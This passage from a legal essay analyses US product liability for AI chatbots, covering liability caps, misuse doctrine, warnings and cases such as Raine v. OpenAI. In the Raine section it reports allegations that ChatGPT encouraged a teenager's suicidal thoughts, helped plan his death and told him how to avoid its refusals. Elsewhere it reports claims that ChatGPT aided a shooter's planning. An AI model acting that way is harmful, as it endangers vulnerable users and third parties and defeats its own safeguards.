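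In most states, however, the Code may not apply to an online AI service. Its sales rules cover goods, which it defines as things movable at the time of sale. A talking toy with an AI model inside is movable, but a chatbot in a web browser probably does not qualify as goods, because the customer receives access to a system that stays on the developer's computers. Courts have often treated software sold on a disc as goods, and a judge could apply the Code to an online service by analogy, but a claimant cannot be sure that a judge will.

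Outside the Code, a court can still refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause under general contract law. It usually looks for both an unfair bargaining process and unreasonably one-sided terms. The claimant has to prove the unfairness without the Code's presumption.

### Waivers of negligence in California

California's rules matter especially for AI because many of the lawsuits are there, including the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Under those rules, how far a company can limit its liability depends on how badly it behaved. Section 1668 of the Civil Code prohibits contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for breaking the law.

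A waiver of ordinary negligence is sometimes valid. Under *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), it is invalid if it affects the public interest, which courts judge by six factors:

- whether the business is of a kind suitable for public regulation
- whether the service is important to the public, and often a necessity
- whether the company offers it to anyone who meets its standards
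- whether the company has much more bargaining power than the customer
- whether it uses a standard contract and offers no option to pay more for protection against negligence
- whether the customer's person or property is under the company's control

A waiver can fail without meeting all six criteria. A chatbot developer offers its service to almost anyone, on standard terms that it will not negotiate with an ordinary user. The developer could argue that nobody needs a chatbot and that users decide for themselves what to do with the answers. That defence would be weaker for a health assistant promoted to people who have trouble seeing a doctor.

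Courts generally will not enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence, the failure to take even minimal care, regardless of the two sides' bargaining power. This could matter if a claimant had evidence that a developer knew of a serious danger in a model, did almost nothing about it, and released the model anyway.

The rule on wilful injury is even stricter, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in a case brought by New England Country Foods. The company sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. New England alleged that VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then ended its relationship with New England. New England sued VanLaw for $6 million. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages, and a federal judge dismissed the case, reasoning that section 1668 prohibited only complete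 exemptions from liability.

In April 2025 the state's seven justices unanimously rejected that interpretation and held that a cap on damages for wilful injury is invalid even between businesses that negotiated it. Otherwise, Liu reasoned, companies could agree in advance on a price for deliberately harming each other. The court did not decide whether VanLaw had done anything that counted as wilful injury.

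Liu also discusses a 1966 case closer to misleading marketing. A company sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety although it knew late-maturing plants were mixed in, and the growers lost half a field. The contract limited damages to the price of the seed. The appeals court held that the limit did not cover deliberate misdescription, and added that if it had, section 1668 would have made it void. A developer that knowingly misdescribed what its model could do might face the same objection to its liability cap.

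Section 1668 does not stop companies from limiting their liability for breach of contract alone, even if the breach is deliberate. For the section to apply, the claimant must show that the company also violated a duty independent of the contract.

### People who never agreed

A contract normally binds only the people who made it. Before Henningsen, this principle worked against injured people because, according to New Jersey Courts, only the actual buyer could use a warranty. In a modern tort case it usually helps them, because a bystander can sue without a contract and the developer cannot rely on terms the bystander never accepted. Section 402A left open whether bystanders could use strict liability, but *Products Liability* reports that courts have increasingly allowed it.

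In the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has instead raised defences that do not require a contract with the victims. In response to one woman's suit, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. A woman whose husband died in the attack, and who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

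Family members may bring two types of claim. Parents who sue for the loss of their child are often claiming for their own loss, and the child's acceptance of the terms does not normally bind them. An estate that sues for what the dead person suffered takes over that person's claim, along with any valid limits on it. In some states, a valid waiver by the person who died can also defeat the family's own claim.

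In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a case like that, OpenAI's terms would be a weak defence against a parent's own claim, and nearly as weak against the estate's claim if the family could cancel the child's agreement.

The developer may still be able to pass on the cost through an indemnity, which is useful against a hospital or a large employer but worth little against an individual with no money.

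### Financial loss without injury

Disclaimers work best when nobody is hurt and the customer has only lost money. One reason is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a customer from using tort law to recover purely financial losses from a product that disappoints. The customer has to sue under the contract, where the liability cap and the warranty disclaimer apply. *Products Liability* describes an airline that bought a used aircraft and sued the engine's manufacturer after an engine failure forced an emergency landing. The court rejected the airline's tort claims for damage to the aircraft because nobody was injured and the loss was economic.

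Courts also expect businesses to look after themselves. In a 1976 case between Kaiser Steel and Westinghouse, a California court held that strict liability did not apply between companies of roughly equal economic strength that had agreed in a commercial contract to limit liability. Liu describes a later case about a study of food-disinfection equipment, in which the contract excluded lost profits and consequential damages. The court upheld the exclusion against claims for breach of contract and negligence. The exclusion would not have blocked a fraud claim, but that claim failed because the customer had not shown wrongdoing separate from the breach of contract.

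This approach makes sense for two large companies with lawyers and insurance. It is harder to defend when a three-person start-up accepts an AI developer's standard terms, since its bargaining position is much like Claus Henningsen's. But the start-up's loss is commercial, so the Code does not presume that the limit is unfair.

Consumers who lose only money have some of the same problems. Someone who pays a tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake has no physical injury, so neither section 18 nor the Code's presumption applies. Consumer-protection law may be that person's best route.

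### The same cap applied to two customers

Suppose an AI assistant tells two customers that a shelf bracket can hold 100 kilograms, when its real limit is 40. One is a consumer who pays $20 a month for the assistant. She uses the brackets to build a raised bed. It collapses and injures her, leaving her with $200,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The other is a furniture company that pays $5,000 a month. It designs a new range around the same figure, discovers the mistake before selling anything, and loses $1 million in profits when it cancels the launch.

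The consumer and the company have both been customers for over a year and accepted the same terms, which limit the developer's liability on any legal theory to the fees that customer paid in the last 12 months. The cap is $240 for the consumer and $60,000 for the company. The table applies if each can otherwise prove a claim and a court treats the assistant as a product.

| Question | Injured consumer | Furniture company |
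|---|---|---|
| Did the customer agree? | Yes, by clicking to accept | Yes, by clicking to accept |
| Does the cap cover the claim? | Yes, the wording includes strict liability | Yes, the wording includes breach of contract |
| Will a court enforce it? | Not against a strict-liability claim for injury | Probably, unless there was fraud or wilful injury |
| Whom does it bind? | The consumer, but not a guest hurt in the same collapse | The company |
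| Most the developer pays | $200,000, less any share for her own fault | $60,000 |

The company has to absorb at least $940,000. It might recover nothing if the terms also excluded lost profits, as VanLaw's contract did.

The consumer's result depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant is a product. If the court decides it is a service, she will probably have to prove negligence, and the developer can argue that the cap validly limits that claim. In California, the court would then apply the Tunkl factors, and she would receive $240 if it upheld the cap.

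## How courts decide what a product is for, and which misuse counts

A use restriction can help a seller where a liability cap cannot. The cap did not limit the strict-liability claim of the woman whose raised bed collapsed. But if the assistant's terms had also forbidden structural calculations, the developer could have argued that she misused the assistant, so it was not defective, or that she was to blame for her own injury.

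US courts decide what a product is for by asking which uses the seller should have expected, and they often look at the seller's marketing. A seller's statement of the product's purpose does not settle the question by itself.

### From intended use to foreseeable use

The first strict-liability decisions referred to the seller's purpose. In Compliance's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* recounts a 1963 case in which the California Supreme Court held a power tool's manufacturer liable for a product that was "unsafe for its intended use". Comments to section 402A, which followed soon after, excluded injuries from mishandling, over-consumption and excessive use. On a strict reading, a chair maker could escape liability whenever somebody stood on a chair to change a light bulb.

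The Restatement (Third) replaced intended use with foreseeable use as the standard. Under section 2, a safer alternative design matters only if it would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and comment m limits these to risks from uses a seller could reasonably be expected to foresee. Sellers do not have to take precautions against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse", or make their products more expensive to protect people from unreasonable behaviour.

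Under comment p, courts consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the seller should have adopted a safer design. But a user's conduct may be "so unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that the seller has no duty to design or warn against it.

A claimant can therefore show that a use was foreseeable and still lose. Knife makers know that some customers will hurt people, but nobody can design a knife that cuts meat but not skin. A chatbot developer has more options, such as training the model to refuse a request, end a conversation or refer it to a human reviewer. Some of these precautions would make the product worse for other people, since a chatbot that stopped at every mention of death would be useless to a student writing about *Hamlet*. The court has to compare the harm a precaution would prevent with the burden it would place on everyone else.

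Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, want courts to give the seller's intentions even less weight. Robert Adler was then a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that regulates most household goods. He and Andrew Popper argue that if people use a product in a reasonably foreseeable way, the manufacturer's contrary intention should neither defeat a tort claim nor limit the Commission's powers. The drafters of comment m were more worried about careful customers having to pay for precautions that only reckless ones need. That worry matters less when the seller has advertised the use, because its ordinary customers then need the protection too.

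### Defect, causation and comparative fault

Comment p lists three issues on which misuse can matter, and a seller will usually raise all of them.

| Issue | The seller's argument | Result if the seller is right |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The product was reasonably safe for every use the seller should have expected | The claimant recovers nothing |
| Causation | The misuse caused the harm, and any defect played no part | The claimant recovers nothing |
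| Comparative fault | The claimant was partly to blame | The claimant's compensation falls by their share of the blame |

Fischer (1979) wrote in the Journal of the Missouri Bar that misuse normally matters because it shows that the product was not defective. Whether a defect caused the injury is a separate question. For example, if a ladder with a weak rung slides off an icy step, the rung is a defect, but it did not cause the fall.

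Whether a court treats a user's conduct as comparative fault or as unforeseeable misuse can affect what she recovers more than any other point in the case. Suppose the woman with the raised bed has losses of $200,000, and a jury finds her 30% to blame for not checking the bracket's packaging. Under comparative fault, the developer pays $140,000. If the jury puts her share at 60%, the developer still pays $80,000 in California, but nothing in the many states that bar a claimant who was mostly at fault. If the court decides that her use was unforeseeable misuse, she recovers nothing in any state, even if she was only slightly careless.

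States also disagree about who bears the burden of proof on misuse, a question that comment p leaves to them. In Louisiana, the injured person must prove that the manufacturer should have expected the use. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the company to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If there is little evidence about how people use a product, the company could win in Louisiana and lose in California on the same facts.

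### LeBouef v. Goodyear: speeding in a fast car

In June 1976, Shelby Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar along a Louisiana back road at more than 100 miles an hour when the tread came off a rear tyre. The car hit a concrete culvert. Leleux died and his passenger, Floyd Dugas, was seriously injured.

Goodyear had designed and tested the tyres for speeds up to about 85 miles an hour. When it ran tyres of this type at 95 to 100 miles an hour for half an hour, about a tenth failed. Ford still fitted them as standard to the Cougar, which could go faster than that. It told owners in the manual that continuous driving above 90 required "high-speed-capability tires", but not whether the car had them.

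In *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), Ford argued that driving faster than the tyres' limit was misuse. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, rejected the argument. Louisiana law made manufacturers liable for dangers in "normal use", and Judge Reavley took this to cover every reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not it was routine or intended. Ford had given the car a 425-horsepower engine and aimed it at young drivers, who were attracted by its speed, so it should have expected some of them to exceed the tyres' limit. It made no difference that speeding was illegal, because Ford could not seriously have expected its customers always to obey the law.

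Ford also argued that the danger was obvious. The judge agreed that everyone knows fast driving is risky, but a driver would not know that the tread might come off. A court could draw the same distinction in a case against a chatbot developer. Most users know that a chatbot can make mistakes but may not know that its safeguards become less reliable in a long conversation.

The court held Ford responsible for the combination of car and tyre, although Ford had not made the tyre and the tyre itself was not defective. A deployer could be in a similar position if it built a medical app on a model that the developer had tested only for general conversation.

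Five years later, in *Johnson v. Tenneco Inc*, the same court, the Fifth Circuit, rejected a jury instruction that defined normal use as all foreseeable uses except misuse. The court explained that what looks like misuse may still legally be normal use.

The marketing evidence in LeBouef was rather thin. Reavley wrote that Ford had "no doubt" exploited the car's power in its marketing, but he cited no advertisements. The decision is also generous to the driver by today's standards. Leleux had been drinking all night, although the trial judge found that this did not contribute to the crash. Louisiana did not then treat ordinary carelessness as a defence to strict liability, whereas a modern jury could reduce the award for his speeding. In 1988 the legislature replaced the "normal use" test with a narrower one.

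### Leichtamer v. American Motors: the Jeep commercials

Paul and Cynthia Vance took Carl and Jeanne Leichtamer for a ride in a Jeep CJ-7 at an off-road club beside an abandoned strip mine. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Leichtamer v. American Motors Corp*, the back of the Jeep rose as it came over the brow of a hill, and it flipped forwards and landed upside down. The Vances died, and the Leichtamers were injured and sued, claiming that a badly supported roll bar had made their injuries worse.

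At trial, the Leichtamers showed the jury television commercials inviting viewers to "discover the rough, exciting world of mountains, forests, rugged terrain". The manufacturer objected that the commercials made no specific promise about the vehicle's quality, and that the Leichtamers had not shown they relied on them.

In *Leichtamer v. American Motors Corp.* (1981), Justice Brown of the Ohio Supreme Court held that the jury could see the company's commercials. Under Ohio law, a design was unreasonably dangerous if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Advertising was relevant to both parts of that test because it shapes what consumers expect and shows how the seller thinks they will use the product. A passenger could therefore use a commercial as evidence without ever having seen it.

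The jury had also awarded $1.1 million in punitive damages, blaming "suggestive advertising" and inadequate testing. Brown decided that the advertising alone did not justify punitive damages, but that the advertising and inadequate testing together did. The sales guide offered the roll bar as "added protection", yet the company had never crash-tested a 1976 Jeep fitted with one. Its only such test was on a 1969 model with a wheelbase ten inches shorter.

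An AI developer would be in a comparable position if it promoted an assistant for a sensitive task without testing it on that task. But Leichtamer does not settle what happens when advertising contradicts a use restriction in the contract, because American Motors had not told buyers to stay on the road.

### Denny v. Ford: an off-road vehicle for the suburbs

Ford contradicted its own marketing in a case about the Bronco II, a small utility vehicle, though in court rather than in the contract. In June 1986 Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer, and her Bronco II rolled over. She and her husband presented evidence that its high centre of gravity, narrow track and short wheelbase made it much more likely to roll over than an ordinary car.

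Ford replied that these features helped the Bronco II drive over rough ground, and that it had not designed the vehicle to be sold as a conventional passenger car. One of its engineers said he would not recommend the Bronco II to someone who mainly wanted a conventional passenger car. But in a marketing manual, Ford had told its sales staff to consider the vehicle's suitability "for commuting and for suburban and city driving". It had also predicted that four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving their children in snow. The Dennys had bought the vehicle because they thought four-wheel drive was safer, and had no interest in going off-road.

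The jury found that the Bronco II was not defective for the purposes of strict liability, but that Ford had breached the implied warranty of merchantability. Nancy Denny was awarded $1.2 million. The two findings looked contradictory, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed both.

In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Titone (1995) explained that a jury could reject a strict liability claim and still find a breach of warranty, because the two claims use different tests. In strict liability, New York juries weigh a product's risks against its overall usefulness, so the Bronco II's value off-road counted in Ford's favour. For the warranty, they ask only whether the product is fit for its ordinary purpose, which Ford's marketing manual helped to show was everyday driving. The jury could reasonably conclude that the vehicle was useful enough off-road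 to pass the first test but too unsafe as a family car to pass the second.

The dissenting judge in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* thought this was illogical. Foreseeable uses include ordinary ones, so a vehicle that is reasonably safe for all its foreseeable uses must be safe for its ordinary use. The objection is sound if the jury considers each use separately, but at this trial Ford used the vehicle's benefits in one use to excuse its dangers in another.

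A claimant could make the Dennys' argument about a chatbot. The developer may say that a warm, agreeable manner makes the chatbot better for most conversations, and a jury may accept that the benefits outweigh the risks overall. The claimant could reply that the developer promoted the chatbot for health questions, and that a chatbot which agrees with its users is unfit for that purpose.

Denny may not help that claimant, because it depends on an implied warranty, which may not cover an online chatbot. Titone also called the circumstances unusual, and New York courts have since confined the split to cases where the purpose the seller marketed differs from the usefulness that justifies the product's risk.

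### Kampen v. American Isuzu: a use the seller did not have to expect

In 1993 Ralph Kampen agreed to look into a noise his daughter had heard under her Isuzu. He raised the car correctly with the jack supplied with it, then put his head and shoulders underneath. The jack collapsed, and the car broke both his collarbones. Kampen had not read the owner's manual, where Isuzu warned that people should use the jack only to change tyres and never get beneath the car while using it.

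By then Louisiana's 1988 statute was in force. It requires a claimant to show that the injury arose from a "reasonably anticipated use", which the law defines as one the manufacturer should reasonably expect of an ordinary person. The legislature meant this to cover fewer uses than the test in LeBouef. Louisiana judges had already held, for instance, that a manufacturer did not have to anticipate that someone would stand on the rear part of a folding chair.

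Isuzu won *Kampen v. American Isuzu Motors, Inc.* (1998) in the Fifth Circuit by nine votes to seven. The result depended largely on how broadly the judges described Kampen's use of the jack. Isuzu obviously expected people to raise cars with it, but the majority decided that Kampen was relying on it to hold a car above his body, against an express warning. To win, he needed evidence that Isuzu should have known people were ignoring that warning. His only evidence came from a metals expert who thought such behaviour was reasonable to expect but had no expertise in how people use jacks.

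The result seems harsh, since many people would probably guess that amateur mechanics sometimes crawl under jacked-up cars. The dissenting judges thought Isuzu should have expected it too. An earlier panel of the same court had wanted to treat Kampen's carelessness as comparative fault, which would have let him recover some damages if he proved the jack was defective. The majority acknowledged that other approaches might be reasonable, but said the legislature had chosen this one.

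Louisiana's rule is unusually strict, but even there a claimant can win after ignoring a warning. The majority compared Kampen's case with one from Missouri, in which a man lost some of his hearing when a handgun misfired during target practice. The manufacturer had told users to wear hearing protection, but it lost because there was evidence it knew that some users did not wear it.

The majority also said that if Isuzu had warned customers against using the jack to change tyres, the warning would have been "legally ineffective", because that was the purpose for which Isuzu supplied the jack. The judges did not need this example to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts, but it is one of the clearest judicial statements that a seller cannot turn a product's main use into misuse by warning against it. On this reasoning, Microsoft could not easily describe using Copilot for office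 tasks as misuse, even if its terms say Copilot is for entertainment.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that over several months it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using, including its humanlike empathy and tendency to agree with users. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation.

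OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint, arguing that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It cited terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and banned attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

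Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". In legal terms, he was saying that the conversations were normal use of the product, not misuse.

Of the three rules OpenAI cited, the age rule helps it least, because a company that offers a free tool for writing and research should expect schoolchildren to use it without asking their parents. In another of the San Francisco lawsuits, the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, says he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, when he would have been 12 or 13.

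The ban on self-harm is not much stronger evidence that the use was unforeseeable. If ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, OpenAI must have prepared it for conversations with suicidal users. But OpenAI can also cite those referrals as evidence that it took reasonable precautions. The jury would then have to decide whether the referrals were enough, or whether a reasonable developer would have made ChatGPT stop the conversation.

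OpenAI's best argument is that Adam got around its safeguards. In a Louisiana case that the Kampen majority cited, a man was hurt by a circular saw after someone removed its guard, and the court upheld the jury's finding that this was not a reasonably anticipated use. But removing a guard takes a deliberate physical act, whereas a chatbot's safeguards may fail during an ordinary conversation. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself told Adam how to avoid its refusals.

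OpenAI could also argue that it did not legally cause Adam's death. US courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though they recognise exceptions. If that argument fails, a jury could still assign part of the fault to Adam. It would normally judge him by what can be expected of someone his age, not by adult standards.

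### The coordinated cases in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy included Raine in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (JCCP No. 5431). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve suits at that stage. They came from courts in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Under coordination, one judge oversees the preparation of all the cases, but each claimant must still prove what happened to them.

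By 1 December, 33 suits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by Focal News, a small local outlet. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The court must decide whether ChatGPT is a product before misuse matters to the strict-liability claims. If the court agrees with OpenAI that it isn't, the company's misuse argument will still matter to the negligence claims, because negligence also depends on which harms the company should have foreseen and allows a jury to divide the blame. These are mostly questions of fact. A judge can decide them without a jury if one side has no real evidence, as happened to Kampen, but OpenAI's records of users'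 conversations make that less likely here.

### When the user harms someone else

In the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI cannot rely on a liability cap against the victims, because they never used ChatGPT. It can still raise the same defence, that the gunman misused the product, because misuse bears on whether the product was defective and what caused the harm. A use restriction can therefore affect people who never agreed to it, at least as evidence.

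Comparative fault helps OpenAI less, because the victims did nothing wrong. States differ on whether a company may reduce its share of liability by blaming a criminal who acted deliberately. OpenAI's existing arguments about foreseeability and duty help it more, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's planned crime.

Car manufacturers once had similar protection when reckless drivers injured other people. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that General Motors should not have built a car that could go so fast, holding that a manufacturer was not bound to guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". Courts in later cases such as *LeBouef* and *Leichtamer* expected manufacturers to prepare for predictable recklessness, but both cases concerned people inside the vehicle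 and dangers that a better tyre or roll bar would have reduced. It is harder to identify a design that would stop a chatbot from helping a murderer who asks innocent-looking questions.

The defence that a misuse was unforeseeable becomes weaker once the company knows about a particular user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who claims she is in danger from an ex-boyfriend who will use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard about the situation, and she sued the next day. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs, but as an emergency measure, not a finding of liability. If the lawyer is right about the timing, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that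 anything the man did during those months was unforeseeable.

### Does forbidding a use make it unforeseeable?

When a company argues in its defence that a user broke its terms of use, its own terms can be evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. A developer that bans the use of its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought about people using it that way, even though the ban may also show that the use was unauthorised and unintended.

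Companies have some good answers to the argument that prohibiting a misuse shows they foresaw it. Many bans are too general to show much foresight. A clause against "illegal activity" covers every crime, so it does not show that the developer foresaw any particular one. A company may also foresee a type of misuse without foreseeing how a determined user would carry it out. And if courts treated every prohibition as an admission, lawyers might advise their clients to write fewer, which would leave users less informed.

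The last of these worries is probably exaggerated. Courts ask what a seller should have expected, so a developer gains little by keeping quiet about an obvious danger. The prohibition is only one piece of evidence, and usually not the most important.

Kampen is a more serious problem for claimants. Isuzu had plainly foreseen that people might get under the car, since it warned them not to, but it still won. Under Louisiana's rule, foreseeing that people might do something dangerous is different from expecting them to do it after a clear warning, so claimants there need evidence of how people actually behave.

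That evidence is much easier to find for a chatbot than for a jack. Isuzu could not watch customers use its jacks, but a chatbot developer stores conversations and can count how often users break a rule. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published the figure six months after Adam Raine died, so it does not prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. The 377 flagged messages would be better evidence of that, if the Raines can prove them.

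The Kampen majority asked what the manufacturer should have expected when it made the product. Isuzu had finished making its jack before Kampen used it, but an AI developer can change its model and safeguards while a customer is still using them. A court could therefore reasonably ask what the developer knew on the day of the harmful conversation.

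## How much a warning protects the seller

Companies often warn against misuses they foresee. Isuzu's warning was enough to defeat Ralph Kampen's claim, but Louisiana's statute is unusually strict toward plaintiffs. In most states, an adequate warning normally defeats a claim for failure to warn, but if the claim is that the seller should have designed the product more safely, the warning is only one factor the jury considers.

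A statement counts as a warning only if it helps people avoid harm, and many clauses in AI companies' terms do not. For example, "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" does not describe what could go wrong or how to prevent it.

### What makes a warning adequate

Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and it is not reasonably safe without them. Sellers do not have to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known. Whether a required warning is adequate depends on its content, how noticeable it is, when users see it and whether it reaches the people in danger.

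Expert witnesses often rely on the American National Standards Institute's safety-label standards to assess a warning's content. A label that follows them identifies the hazard, the harm it could cause and how to avoid it, under a signal word such as "danger" or "warning". Complying with the standards does not guarantee that a court will find a warning adequate, but an injured person will certainly use any violation against the manufacturer, according to *Everything You Want To Know About Warnings In Less Than 2 Hours*, a guide by two defence lawyers and the chair of the committee behind the standards.

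A notice that "AI can make mistakes" states the hazard but not the possible harm, and the only precaution it implies is to check everything. A developer might argue that it didn't need to warn users because everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, but in LeBouef, Ford made a similar argument about fast driving and lost.

However, too much detail can make a warning less useful. In *Hood v. Ryobi America* (1999), a man removed the guards from a saw, against the manufacturer's warnings, and lost part of his thumb when the blade came off. He claimed that nobody had warned him about that particular danger. The federal appeals court rejected his claim and observed that labels listing every possible accident would be too long for people to read.

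A warning deep in a chatbot's terms of use is weak on prominence, timing and audience. Most users will not notice it, and those who do will probably see it when they sign up, perhaps months before they ask about chest pain. People who never accept the terms, such as patients using a clinic's chatbot, will not see it. A notice beside the answer does better on all three points, but advertising can still outweigh it, which is one of the complaints about Tesla's warnings to drivers.

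Sellers may also have to warn people after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires this if a reasonable seller would do it, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden.

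States disagree about whether manufacturers must warn owners after a sale. In 1979 the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to expect manufacturers to trace every owner of a household fan or lawnmower and warn them each year about safety improvements. An AI developer would have a harder time raising that objection, because it can show every user a warning the same day.

### Comment j and comment l

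Courts have to balance product safety against people's responsibility to follow instructions, as Silverglate discusses in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Sellers' strongest argument used to come from comment j to section 402A, under which a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for people who follow the warning is not defective. Taken literally, this lets a manufacturer put a label on a dangerous machine instead of a guard, even if the guard would be cheap.

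The Restatement (Third) calls this "unfortunate language" and replaces it. Under comment l to section 2, a seller must design a risk out of a product if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of that risk. A warning is normally enough when no reasonable safer design exists, but it is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The Restatement points out that a warning may never reach some users, and that others may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it.

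In one example, a worker on a garbage truck loses his balance while jumping onto the back step, and his foot goes into the compactor. Large red letters on the truck warn workers to keep their hands and feet away. He could have read the warning and still slipped, so a court can ask whether the truck needed a guard.

Comment j can also help injured people. If the seller gave no adequate warning, Texas courts presume that the user would have followed one, so the claimant doesn't have to prove it. The seller can rebut this presumption with evidence that the user would have ignored an adequate warning.

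### Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez

Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch tyre at work, fitting it to a wheel with a 16.5-inch rim, when the tyre exploded and the wheel hit him in the head. He had seen the picture on the tyre's red and yellow label, which showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Goodrich also used the label to warn people never to put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, because the tyre would "break with explosive force", and never to lean over it while inflating it.

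He had not realised that the sizes were different. Another 16-inch tyre had just come off the same rim, so he assumed that the new one would fit. There was also no evidence that his employer had provided the safety cage or extension hose that Goodrich recommended on the label.

Martinez complained about the tyre's bead, the ring of steel wire that holds it against its rim, and did not criticise the label. Goodrich had made the bead from a band of parallel wires joined at the ends, and it tended to break near the join. Goodyear had begun using a stronger single-strand bead in some tyres in 1977, and General Tire had used one in the same type of tyre as Martinez's since 1982. Goodrich adopted the stronger bead for another type in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that hurt him. One of Goodrich's own experts testified that on the wrong rim the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch,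 but the stronger one would hold until at least 130.

Goodrich could not claim that the accident was unforeseeable. In 1976 B.F. Goodrich, one of the two companies that later merged to form Goodrich, burst a mismatched tyre in a test. The test's stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

The jury put all the blame on Goodrich and awarded the family $5.5 million in compensation and $11.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court removed the punitive damages. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), five of the Texas Supreme Court's nine judges upheld the finding that the tyre was defective. They refused to follow comment j and treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh against the danger and the available alternatives. They noted that people often fail to follow basic instructions. A Goodrich engineer had agreed at trial that design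 matters more than warnings, because people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

Justice Hecht, who wrote the dissent, agreed that comment j was wrong and that comment l was about right. He objected that the majority had applied comment l as if its first sentence were missing. A safer design is necessary only when the warning leaves a significant risk, and he thought this one did not. Only one other person had ever claimed to be injured while fitting a tyre with such a label to the wrong rim, although manufacturers had made thousands of the tyres and more than 30 million of the rims. The stronger bead would only have raised the pressure at which a mismatched tyre exploded, while following the label would have prevented the injury.

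Hecht also distinguished Martinez from the worker on the garbage truck. Martinez had changed about a thousand tyres and admitted that he knew not to lean over one, so he had not simply slipped. Hecht argued that careful customers will pay higher prices if manufacturers have to redesign products for people like him. He gave the example of an aerosol can, which a manufacturer might redesign so that it would not explode in a fire, although he thought a warning ought to be enough.

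Hecht's accident figures are his best argument because they are evidence that the label worked, but they are not conclusive. The court heard of 34 claims over fifteen years, nearly all involving tyres without a picture warning, but nobody can calculate how much the label reduced the risk without knowing how many of those tyres were in use. His argument about leaning also addresses only part of the accident. A label on the tyre could not show the size of the rim, and Martinez's mistake about the size was the kind of inadvertence that comment l is meant to address.

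The majority accepted that a low accident rate might persuade many juries. An AI developer could therefore defend its design by using its conversation records to show that users became more careful after it introduced a notice.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reached a similar result in a case described in FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*. A milling machine reversed over a worker after its alarm failed to sound. The manufacturer had warned people, in the manual and on a sign, to stay ten feet away. The court still upheld an award of $16.7 million because warnings do not "immunize" a manufacturer from liability for a defective design.

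Texas claimants still have a difficult case to prove. A state statute requires a person who alleges a design defect to show that a safer alternative existed. The Texas Supreme Court later added, in an opinion by Chief Justice Hecht, that a judge can decide whether a product's risks outweigh its usefulness if reasonable people could not disagree. A developer with an excellent warning might then win without a jury.

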